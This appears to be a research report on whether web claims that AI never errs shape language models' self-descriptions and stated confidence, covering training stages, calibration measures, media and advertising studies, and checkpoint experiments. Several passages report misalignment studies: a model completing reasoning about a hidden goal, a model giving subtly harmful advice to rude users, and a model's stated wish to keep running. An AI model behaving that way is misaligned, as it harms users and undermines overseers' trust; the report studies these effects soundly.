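# Claims of AI infallibility in training data and what language models know about themselves

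## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage will continue. They learn to do this by training on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. Some of this text is about artificial intelligence, including advertisements, news reports, technical papers, novels and forum arguments, and some of it describes AI as free of error, perfectly objective or never tired. Such a statement, whether about AI in general or one product, is an *infallibility claim*. *AI discourse* means all the text about AI systems in a training collection, whether favourable, critical or fictional.

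The hypothesis is that infallibility claims leave a mark on the models that train on them, and through the models on the people who use them. It is really several hypotheses joined end to end:

1. Web text contains infallibility claims, in amounts large enough to matter.
2. A model learns from this text, as a fact about AI, that AI does not err.
3. The model applies the fact to itself.
4. The confidence that the model states about its own work rises.
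5. Its users trust it more than its performance warrants.
6. What they write about it returns to the web, where later models learn from it.

No known study tests the whole chain, and each link can hold or fail independently. The web might contain many claims of infallibility and just as much mockery of chatbot blunders, in which case a model would learn mainly that people disagree. A model might complete the phrase "computers never" with "make mistakes" but, when a user asks about its own reliability, produce a disclaimer that its developer trained into it. A model's stated confidence might be too high for reasons unrelated to what people write about AI. And people might trust a model too much even if it doesn't overstate its reliability, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other information. Finding overconfident models and overtrusting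 users would therefore not settle the hypothesis, since both could exist even if nobody had ever claimed on the web that computers are infallible.

One precondition for the return to the web is already in place. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) compares two families of models whose training text is public. Pythia learned from the Pile, a collection that predates the wide circulation of chatbot transcripts. The newer OLMo 2 learned from a collection that includes such transcripts, so it was trained partly on the output of earlier models, which can include their remarks about themselves.

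### Text that fulfils itself

The idea that text about AI can bring about what it describes owes its current form to Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In March 2025 he published *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* under his online name, TurnTrout (2025). The post is about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. He argued that a powerful model trained to predict blog posts about the bad goals of powerful models becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. He proposed testing this by first measuring existing models, then comparing remedies at a small scale, and only then running large trials at an AI company. In *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, the magazine Transformer quotes him calling the effect still "pretty hypothetical". Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) have since tested the misalignment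 version in a controlled study, *Alignment Pretraining*, and found an effect.

Two objections from the discussion under Turner's post also apply to infallibility. One commenter expected that a sufficiently capable AI would rediscover deception even if its developers had filtered it out of the training data. Turner replied that this missed his point about disposition, since a model can contain the information that deception exists without being inclined to deceive. Similarly, a model can contain the information that people call AI infallible without behaving as if it were. The other objection concerned Turner's evidence, an estimate of which training passages had most influenced a model's stated wish to keep running. A script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, ranked first, but the commenter Bronson Schoen pointed out that the second was a scene in which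 an exhausted man faces a snake. Stories about people contain plenty of both self-preservation and unearned certainty, so a model could pick up either from text that isn't about AI.

The infallibility hypothesis extends Turner's idea, with one difference. A model that learns from stories of deceitful AI can make them come true by deceiving. Claims in the training data that AI never errs can change how a model describes itself and how sure it sounds, but not how often it errs. The hypothesis therefore predicts a gap between the model's stated and actual reliability.

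### How developers make a language model

*Pretraining* is the first stage and by far the largest. The developer runs a vast body of text through the model and adjusts it to better predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, that predicting the next token in a worked multiplication requires arithmetic, and that predicting it in a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama. The result of pretraining is a *base model*, which is not yet an assistant. Šekrst observes that it may follow a question with another question, because questions often follow one another in ordinary text.

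*Midtraining* continues the same exercise on a smaller, more selective set of texts. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes general text with code, mathematics and instruction-formatted material.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example dialogues in which an assistant answers well. People then choose the better of two candidate answers, a second network called a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers leave out the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Many developers also add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a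 program can check.

The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 family of models, which gives an idea of the proportions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, plus another 50 billion to accustom the smaller model to long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens, which is under one per cent of the total.

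Post-training matters despite its small share of the training text, and its text also differs in kind. Pretraining includes infallibility claims because they happen to be on the web, whereas, as Šekrst stresses, someone decided to include every sentence in the example dialogues. A finished assistant's boastful self-description could come from either source, and readers can't tell which from its answer alone.

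### Two routes from text to behaviour

An infallibility claim could work on a model as a *statement*. *Taken out of context* (2023) made this plausible with an experiment. The researchers fine-tuned a base model (trained it a little further) on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers every question in German. When the prompt called for a response from Pangolin, the model responded in German. The prompt did not tell it to use German, and Marks and colleagues, in retelling the result, note that training included no examples of German answers. Acting on a fact learned in training when the prompt does not mention it is called *out-of-context reasoning*, and larger models were better at it. In a harder variant, the chatbot was identified only by a description, such as the company behind it, so the model had to combine two learned facts. Infallibility claims resemble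 this variant because they concern AI as a class, and a model has to combine them with the fact that it is an AI.

The other route is *imitation*. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Since the Assistant is an AI, the model may fill in its traits from AI characters in the training data. In one demonstration, they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips, a common motif in stories about AI takeover. They think it very unlikely that post-training had rewarded that goal. A model could similarly pick up the manner of a fictional computer that never errs, even if its training data contained no statement that AI makes no errors.

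The character does not have to be an AI, either. The experiments in *Story Imprinting* (2026) used stories with only human characters. In some, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After fine-tuning on both kinds, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit more often, even in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories. In another experiment, only 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helper giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave such advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. These are fine-tuning results, and pretraining may have different effects. But they suggest that a model could learn to sound certain from self-assured human experts in its training text, since an assistant resembles them, even if a developer deleted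 every claim of AI infallibility.

The routes also call for different tests. If the effect comes from the statement itself, a dry sentence in an encyclopaedia should have an effect, and a boastful robot who never mentions its accuracy should have little. If the effect comes from imitation, the reverse should hold. The distinction is less sharp on Marks and colleagues' account, which treats a statement about the Assistant and an example of its conduct as evidence about the same character. They say they do not know how complete that account is.

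### Self-description, self-knowledge and confidence

A *self-description* is anything a model states about itself, true or false, such as "I never get tired" or "I can make mistakes". *Self-knowledge* is the degree to which such statements match the model's measured behaviour and abilities. A self-description can be true and still show very little self-knowledge. If a developer trains a model to end every medical answer with a reminder that it may be wrong, the reminder is accurate, but it doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones because it follows both.

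Šekrst sets two conditions for a machine's statement about itself to count as evidence for what it reports. The statement must refer to the machine that produces it, and it must depend on the state it reports. Šekrst writes about consciousness and concludes, among other things, that trained denials of consciousness are no better as evidence than trained affirmations. By analogy, a trained disclaimer about reliability is no better as evidence than a trained claim to be reliable. Reliability is easier to test than consciousness, however, because anyone can give the model a hundred tasks and count how many it gets right.

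*Confidence* attaches to a particular task or answer. Researchers can obtain it by asking the model for a number or by reading the probabilities it assigns to its tokens. In an early and influential study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) distinguished the probability that a given answer is correct, P(True), from the probability that the model knows the answer before it has proposed one, P(IK), for "I know". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that numbers stated in words and numbers derived from token probabilities do not measure the same thing. The hypothesis about infallibility claims mainly concerns stated confidence, which is the kind users see.

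Kadavath and colleagues also caution in a footnote that a model that seems to report whether it knows an answer may only be estimating how hard the question is for anyone. They found some evidence of self-knowledge, since two models of similar ability but different pretraining were each somewhat better at predicting their own knowledge than the other's. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, are more pessimistic. They asked 20 models whether they could solve particular items from six sets of test questions. After they adjusted for differences in overall performance, a model that answered yes was hardly more likely to succeed than one that answered no to the same item. They conclude that models know something about what language models as a class can do but little about themselves.

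If stated confidence rests largely on a general estimate of what language models can do, then general claims about AI could affect it. But Moran and Whiting did not trace that estimate to AI discourse, and it may equally come from signs of difficulty in the questions.

### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence agrees with its actual rate of success. In the standard illustration, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, also use, 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should turn out correct. To put a number on departures from this, researchers sort the predictions into M bins by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

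ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |, summed over the bins m = 1 to M

Here n is the number of predictions and nₘ is the number in bin m. Each bin contributes its share of the predictions times the gap between its accuracy and its average confidence, so a perfect score is zero.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) describes as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Moran and Whiting use the word "calibration" for this property.

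*Overconfidence* is average stated confidence minus the success rate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) uses this definition.

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Three models each attempt 100 tasks, and each succeeds on 60.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60% on every task | 95% on the 60 successes, 85% on the 40 failures | 100% on every task |
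| Mean confidence | 60% | 91% | 100% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 31 points | 40 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Model B discriminates perfectly, because the success has the higher confidence in all 2,400 possible pairs of a success and a failure, but it is poorly calibrated. Its successes sit in a bin with accuracy 1 and confidence 0.95, which contributes 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Its failures sit in a bin with accuracy 0 and confidence 0.85, which contributes 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34. The sum is 0.37. Overconfidence is lower, at 0.31, because the slight underconfidence on the successes is subtracted rather than added.

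The error also depends on the bins. With five equal bins instead of ten, all of Model B's answers would fall in the 80% to 100% bin, and the error would drop to 0.31 without any change in the model.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a very similar pair of imaginary models to argue that ranking models by calibration error can favor the wrong one. A user who learned to accept only Model B's answers above 90% would never accept a mistake, but a user who took its confidence scores at face value would expect 34 of its 40 wrong answers to be right. Both calibration and discrimination matter in practice, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) also argues, because poor calibration misleads people about what a score means, and a score without discrimination carries no information.

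All of these measures depend on correct marking. Cacioli had to revise an earlier version of the study after finding that the automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, largely because it failed to recognise answers embedded in longer sentences. The correction raised the measured accuracy of the four models by 2.7 to 13.3 points. Marking errors of that size would distort the results of a study of overconfidence.

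Model C behaves as a model would if it adopted an infallibility claim literally. A weaker influence would raise confidence on all tasks. If Model A's confidence rose from 60% to 90% on every task, its overconfidence would go from 0 to 30 points and its AUROC would stay at 0.5. The effect would therefore appear in overconfidence and calibration error. Discrimination would fall only if confidence came so close to 100% that it no longer separated successes from failures. The rise alone would not show what caused it, because large networks can become overconfident without any text about AI, as Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers, and the reward models used in post-training tend to favour confident answers.

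## What web text says about AI

For the first step of the argument to hold, web text would have to describe AI as free of error often enough to matter. Researchers have analysed a good deal of writing about AI, but mostly to find out whether it is favourable. An article can be favourable without claiming that AI is infallible. For example, it might credit a program with spotting tumours faster than a radiologist without saying that the program never misses one. A study that sorts articles into positive and negative would group this article with an advertisement that promises perfect accuracy.

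### News coverage

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia (Nielsen, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*). The articles often presented AI as a competent solution to problems ranging from cancer to coffee delivery. Journalists rarely asked whether it was the best solution (Oxford Martin School, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, 2018).

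Companies therefore had an easy route into the news, and they have the most to gain from overstating how reliable their products are. But these findings cover the articles' topics and sources, not whether anyone said that AI makes no errors. The team's strongest description of the coverage, that it led readers to expect technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem", is about the range of AI's abilities, which could be wide even if AI still made mistakes. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies of AI coverage, most of which found "largely positive evaluations", but coverage can be positive without claiming that AI is infallible.

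*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzes 208 articles about AI from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, with high agreement. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The most common benefit, mentioned in 57% of articles, was that AI is fast, capable or works well. The most common cost, mentioned in 53%, was that it has shortcomings. Some articles made both points, for instance by praising one system and faulting another.

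None of the published categories isolates claims that AI is infallible. The "works well" category would include both modest praise and promises of perfection. The category closest to a claim of objectivity, AI that reduces bias or inequality, applied to 7% of articles, but an article can say that AI reduces bias without claiming that it has none.

Extravagant language was rare in the study. The coders looked for hype, meaning extremely positive or grandiose expectations, and for disappointment, meaning statements that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations. Most articles contained neither, and disappointment was the more common of the two. Hype was often confined to a sentence or two connected to someone with a stake in the product. Of the articles that quoted only people invested in the product, 71% were mainly favourable, compared with 12% of those that quoted no such person. Part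 of that gap may come from the choice of subject, since a reporter covering a product launch will call the company. Either way, if infallibility claims reach newspapers, they are most likely to appear in quotations from vendors.

Later coverage doesn't look much more boastful. João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the arrival of ChatGPT. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found fascination, but also a good deal of tension and uncertainty. The newspapers tended to treat AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as open, and all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. These comparisons credit AI with great power, but like descriptions of AI as useful, they don't claim that it is accurate.

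### What the public says

News articles are a small part of the web, and much of the rest comes from people who are neither journalists nor vendors. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, to complete the sentence "AI is like". They surveyed about a thousand people a month for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. After discarding answers that resembled ChatGPT's own, they had 11,790 metaphors. A program grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 dominant metaphors, eleven of which appear here.

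| Metaphor | Share of answers | Trend over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | none clear |
| Brain | 10% | none clear |
| Search engine | 9% | falling |
| Assistant | 8% | rising |
| Robot | 8% | rising |
| Computer | 7% | falling |
| Genie | 4% | none clear |
| Teacher | 3% | rising |
| Friend | 2% | rising |
| God | 1% | rising |
| Thief | 0.5% | none clear |

The god metaphor comes closest to infallibility, but only 141 people chose it. One respondent explained the choice by saying "It knows everything". The genie stands for power more than reliability, and one respondent chose it because a genie can create both good and bad things. Other respondents mentioned error directly, with one comparing AI to an assistant who is "prone to making mistakes" and another to an uncle who is right half the time.

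Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for warmth and competence by comparing its wording with established word lists. Nearly all the dominant metaphors scored positive on both. Over the period, warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%, as people compared AI less to computers and search engines and more to friends, teachers and assistants. The fall in competence is hard to reconcile with a public increasingly convinced that AI never errs, though even a high score wouldn't amount to a claim of infallibility. These are survey answers, and people may write differently online.

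In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles published between 2018 and mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified accounts on Twitter (now X) up to April 2023. They mapped words so that those with similar uses lay close together, then looked for clusters, which they treated as building blocks of the discussion. The selection of clusters they print includes efficiency, competitive advantage, bias, misinformation, fear and existential risk. Another cluster concerns the automation of "repetitive" and "tedious" work, which is perhaps the closest the list comes to the idea of a machine that never tires. They label none of the clusters as accuracy or freedom from error.

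That is only weak evidence that such claims are rare. The list is a selection. The method also finds topics, whereas "never makes a mistake" can occur in a text on any topic. The researchers also deleted *stop words*, very common words that carry little meaning by themselves, before the analysis. Lists of stop words usually include "not", and without it "AI is biased" and "AI is not biased" look the same.

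Anthis and colleagues also held 57 interviews with people who work in AI. One interviewee, identified as Paul, said in 2023 that "There's no such thing as bias in an AI". The researchers quote this as an example of professionals blaming the data for biased results, so in context Paul accepts that the output can be biased, even though the sentence by itself claims perfect objectivity. Another interviewee, who said that a computer is only as biased as the data it receives, also accepts this.

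### Claims in advertising

The clearest literal claims of AI infallibility appear in advertising, and some of the clearest examples are for legal research tools. General-purpose chatbots had embarrassed lawyers by inventing court cases, an error known as *hallucination*. Vendors responded with tools that retrieve documents from a legal database and then have a language model write an answer from them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, collected vendors' promises about these tools. LexisNexis offered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext wrote that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". An executive at Thomson Reuters slightly more carefully described hallucinations as reduced "to nearly zero".

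The researchers then tested the LexisNexis tool and two Thomson Reuters tools on more than 200 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance to avoid choosing ones that suited the results, and marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. One Westlaw answer included the claim that the Supreme Court of Nebraska had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a matter of federal law. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, so close to half of its complete answers were hallucinations.

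All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but Magesh and colleagues concluded that the vendors had overstated their claims. Whether each claim was literally false depends on its wording. LexisNexis's promise was about linked citations, and a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence it is cited for. Magesh and colleagues note that marketing material often doesn't define "hallucination".

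No later test of legal research tools exactly repeats the one by Magesh and colleagues. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, scored ChatGPT and three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions about US law. The four products scored about 80% for accuracy and between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% overall for lawyers working without generative AI. These scores are impressive but well short of error-free. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing, so the results don't show whether the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved.

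Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, evaluated eight research systems that paired two search methods with four language models. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system and the body of law. The best system, which used GPT-5, had such a claim in 8% of its answers on civil law and 20% on European data protection law. These were not commercial products, and some of the models were already old, but the results suggest that retrieval alone doesn't justify calling a system "hallucination-free".

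A claim about an AI product's accuracy can be badly wrong even if it doesn't promise infallibility. The company Workado advertised a program that it said could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. In an April 2025 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found the program only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. According to the complaint, Workado had marketed the program for ordinary writing, but its model had learned to classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order, issued in August 2025, forbids the company to make claims about the effectiveness of such products without reliable evidence. The order can't remove copies of the old advertisement from existing collections of web text.

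The legal advertisements complicate the hypothesis because each company praised its own product by contrasting it with AI that makes mistakes. LexisNexis began its sentence with "Unlike other vendors", and Casetext with "Unlike even the most advanced LLMs" (large language models). Thomson Reuters reminded customers of the "horror stories" in which generative AI invents things. A model trained on these sentences would learn that CoCounsel doesn't invent facts and that language models in general do. If it then applied the general statement to itself, as the hypothesis supposes, it should become less confident.

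### Text about failure, and text about older systems

The web also contains a large body of text about AI getting things wrong. In the newspaper sample of Vicsek and colleagues, half of the articles mentioned shortcomings and a quarter raised bias or inequality. Legal cases have since added to this text. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court cases involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the cases, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. Many such cases produce a filing, a court's response and perhaps a news story, all of which can end up on the web.

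Text that criticizes claims of AI infallibility often repeats them. The FTC's announcement quotes the 98% figure, and Magesh and colleagues put "hallucination-free" in their title with a question mark. Demir's introduction mentions tools "marketed as hallucination-free" in the same sentence as their error rates. A count of the phrase would therefore include both advertising and criticism of it. It is an open question whether a model trained on both learns the rebuttal along with the claim or mainly learns to associate AI with the phrase.

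Web text about AI also contains many outdated descriptions. A 2021 article quoted by Vicsek and colleagues calls the AI systems of the day "clunky and erratic at times", and another treats IBM's Watson, once a symbol of technical prowess, as a lesson in hubris. A model trained on these articles today is far more capable than the systems they describe, so it would underestimate its own abilities if it took the descriptions as facts about AI in general. Newer text can also repeat old findings. In the second half of 2026, Demir repeated the error rates that Magesh and colleagues had measured in the spring of 2024, as did Das and colleagues.

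The influence of older text about AI depends on its volume. In the three American newspapers, Vicsek and colleagues found very little coverage of AI before 2016, a first peak in 2019, a decline, and then a surge in 2023. If the wider web followed the same pattern, most text about AI in a recent training collection was written after ChatGPT's release, when both praise for chatbots and complaints about their mistakes multiplied.

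### From the web to the training set

Developers usually remove duplicate pages from web text before training, because training a model on the same page many times adds little. Suppose a web crawl contains 900 copies of one press release that calls a product error-free, and 100 separately written articles about the product's errors. The infallibility claim appears in 90% of these documents, but after the developer reduces the copies to one, it appears in one of 101, or about 1%. Removing duplicates lowers the share of whichever claims are copied more, so it would also reduce a news agency's widely reprinted report about a chatbot's mistake to a single copy.

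Removing duplicates from training data doesn't catch every repeated claim. Programs that look for near-copies typically compare overlapping runs of words, so they miss a claim that every reseller rewrites. A slogan at the foot of thousands of otherwise different pages also stays in the data, unless the developer removes repeated passages as well as repeated documents.

Quality filtering changes the proportions again. Simple rules discard pages with too little continuous text or too many repeated lines. Many developers then use a *classifier*, a small model that scores each page by its resemblance to examples of good text, such as encyclopaedia articles or clear explanations, and keep only the high-scoring pages. A research paper about hallucination will probably score higher than a product page made up of slogans, which would tilt the training set towards criticism. But a polished company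 report may also score higher than a forum thread mocking a chatbot. Some developers also repeat their best-scoring text during training, which partly reverses the effect of removing duplicates. The share of infallibility claims could therefore be much higher or lower in a training set than on the web, so it makes more sense to count them in the finished set.

### How to count infallibility claims

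Tools exist for counting infallibility claims in open training collections. Šekrst used one to count the stock phrases chatbots use to describe themselves, and everyday phrases for comparison, in the Pile and in Dolma, a later collection. None of the counted phrases is an infallibility claim, but the same method would work for those claims.

Claims such as "AI never makes mistakes" can be counted in training data with an index of *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive tokens. *Infini-gram* (2024) explains how such an index can cover trillions of tokens. Each position in the collection marks the start of a passage that runs to the end, and the index lists the positions in the dictionary order of their passages. All the passages that begin with "AI never makes mistakes" are therefore next to each other. A program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, and the distance between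 the two gives the number of occurrences. In a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, the size of Dolma, each search takes little more than 40 halvings. The index needs seven bytes per token, or about 18 terabytes for Dolma. On another large collection, the fastest version returned a count in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

Because collections differ in size, Šekrst converts counts to rates:

rate per billion tokens = (occurrences / tokens in the collection) × 1,000,000,000

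A study of infallibility claims could count phrases such as "AI is never wrong", "AI does not make mistakes" and "AI never gets tired". It would also need to count opposing phrases, such as "AI makes mistakes" and "AI can be wrong", because the frequency of the first group is hard to interpret without a comparison. Older text may use "computers" where newer text uses "AI", so the study should search for both.

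*Infini-gram* searches for tokens rather than words. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used it to count medical diagnoses, notes that a capital letter or a leading space can change the tokens and therefore the count. Each spelling needs its own query, and a single query can join at most four alternatives with "or". To find looser wordings, a researcher could search for "AI" and "infallible" near each other, but the two words can be up to 1,000 tokens apart, which is several paragraphs, so many of the hits would be unrelated to the claim.

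Someone therefore has to read a sample. The index can also retrieve the documents that contain a phrase, and a person can check whether each one asserts the claim, denies it, quotes it or attributes it to a fictional robot. If, again with invented numbers, the phrases occurred 4,000 times in Dolma and 50 of 200 randomly chosen occurrences were sincere, the estimate would be 1,000 sincere claims, with a 95% margin of error of about 240 either way. That is 0.38 sincere claims per billion tokens.

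Such a figure would be a lower limit, because people can call AI infallible in more ways than any list of phrases can cover. It would also apply to the indexed collection, which may not be exactly what a model learned from. Šekrst points out that the indexed version of Dolma only approximates the training text of OLMo 2. Outsiders can't make the count at all for models whose developers keep their training text private, including the most widely used chatbots.

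## Where a model's statements about itself enter in training

Counting a phrase in a training set doesn't show whether a model learned it. Šekrst combined such counts with tests of models at successive points in training to find out where their statements about consciousness come from. No known study does the same for statements about reliability, so Šekrst's is the closest available guide to where a model might pick up a claim that it is infallible.

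### Following a sentence through training

Developers often save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. Šekrst gave the same items to 34 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 410 million *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts) and to 32 checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model with about a billion. Šekrst also tested two checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters to check whether size affected the results. The developer of OLMo 2 had also released versions from after fine-tuning on example dialogues and after the preference training that followed, so Šekrst could test those separately from the finished assistant, which had also gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

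Šekrst finalized the test's forty items after a pilot. Twelve measure the probability the model assigns to certain next words, for instance after "As an AI language model, I don't have". Ten compare the probabilities of whole sentences, such as "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today". Eight are chat requests, which only the post-trained versions received.

The remaining ten are statements such as "I have feelings", each of which appears in five contexts:

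- a plain question with space for an answer
- a story in which someone asks a chatbot the question
- a quotation of the statement, followed by "was generated by"
- a report of what "the model" did when asked
- a question that follows the sentence "You are a system with no inner life whatsoever"

Most of these contexts suit a base model, which can continue a story even though it hasn't learned to answer questions. Each checkpoint produced 25 continuations for each combination, or 1,250 texts.

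### Base models write about talking machines

Pythia almost never wrote as an AI. A search for phrases such as "I am an AI" matched 62 of the smaller model's 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst read all 62 and found that the matches were accidental. After "Are you conscious?", the model continued as a person might, for example as an interviewee answering a reporter.

The OLMo 2 base model wrote as an AI more often, but mainly in fiction. It produced no such texts at one billion tokens of pretraining, but they had appeared by 147 billion and then levelled off. Šekrst found 765 of them among 40,000 continuations, and 74% of these came from the context in which the model continues a story about a chatbot. After a plain question, the model wrote as an AI in only 0.8% of continuations. Across all contexts, 29% of continuations mentioned an AI in the third person, as in "the chatbot replied".

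Šekrst expresses this as a ratio:

ρ = continuations in which the model speaks as an AI / continuations that mention an AI in the third person

The ratio was 0.008 for the smaller Pythia model and 0.058 for OLMo 2 at the end of the main phase of pretraining. For the finished assistant it was 1.95, more than thirty times the OLMo 2 figure.

### Example dialogues make the AI voice the default

Almost all of that change came from fine-tuning on example dialogues. This stage raised the share of continuations in which OLMo 2 spoke as an AI from 1.8% to 31.1%, and the later stages raised it only to 33.8%. The dialogues contain about 0.65 billion tokens, compared with four trillion in pretraining.

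The phrase counts suggest why so little text had such a large effect. These are occurrences per billion tokens:

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I don't have personal opinions | 0 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
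| I don't have access | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Šekrst estimated the size of the dialogues from the number of characters, so the rate of 2,664 could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 2,900, which is still far higher than Dolma's 0.28. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 1,737 times in the dialogues and 742 times in Dolma, although Dolma is about 4,000 times as large. The preference data include rejected answers as well as preferred ones, so the high rate there doesn't show that anyone preferred the phrase.

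None of the phrases is about accuracy. The closest to a claim of infallibility is "I don't have personal opinions", which a user might take as a promise of objectivity. That phrase comes almost entirely from post-training.

### Why newer web text did not install the formula

Šekrst had expected OLMo 2 to learn the standard denial before post-training, because its pretraining text includes chatbot transcripts, and had expected Pythia not to learn it. The results did not match this prediction. The main test used the unfinished sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have", with six candidates for the next word. A model that had learned the denial should have favoured "feelings", "emotions" or "opinions".

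At the end of the main phase of pretraining, OLMo 2 gave "access" a probability of 96% and "feelings" 0.1%. The probability of "feelings" had stayed at about 2% or less since the first billion tokens. Pythia ended with similar probabilities, 94% for "access" and 0.5% for "feelings".

This comes from ordinary English, where people often write that they don't have access to something. In Dolma, "I don't have access" is 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings", and a few hundred chatbot disclaimers are too few to offset that. In the example dialogues, the ratio is only about four to one. After training on these dialogues, OLMo 2 gave "opinions" 30%, "feelings" 25% and "access" 24%.

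The prediction failed for this formula, but newer web text may have had an effect. OLMo 2's base checkpoints wrote as an AI in 1.9% of continuations, versus 0.15% for the Pythia model. Transcripts could explain some of the difference, although OLMo 2 is also larger and trained on far more text. Since most of these continuations were stories, web text may be enough to teach a model how chatbots talk without making it talk that way by default.

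### Preference training and the wording of the question

Preference training changed how OLMo 2 answered questions about its inner life. The table covers all ten statements, and its last column also includes the effect of reinforcement learning.

| | Base model | After example dialogues | After preference training | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question: asserts | 30% | 25% | 12% | 8% |
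| Plain question: denies | 41% | 44% | 61% | 59% |
| Told it has no inner life: denies | 54% | 96% | 92% | 92% |

A program sorted the continuations by searching for words such as "yes", "no" and "I don't", so the base model's percentages partly reflect how common those words are. The changes between training stages are more informative. After training on example dialogues, the model used the vocabulary of an AI, but it claimed an inner life about as often as before when asked a plain question. Preference training then halved the frequency of those claims.

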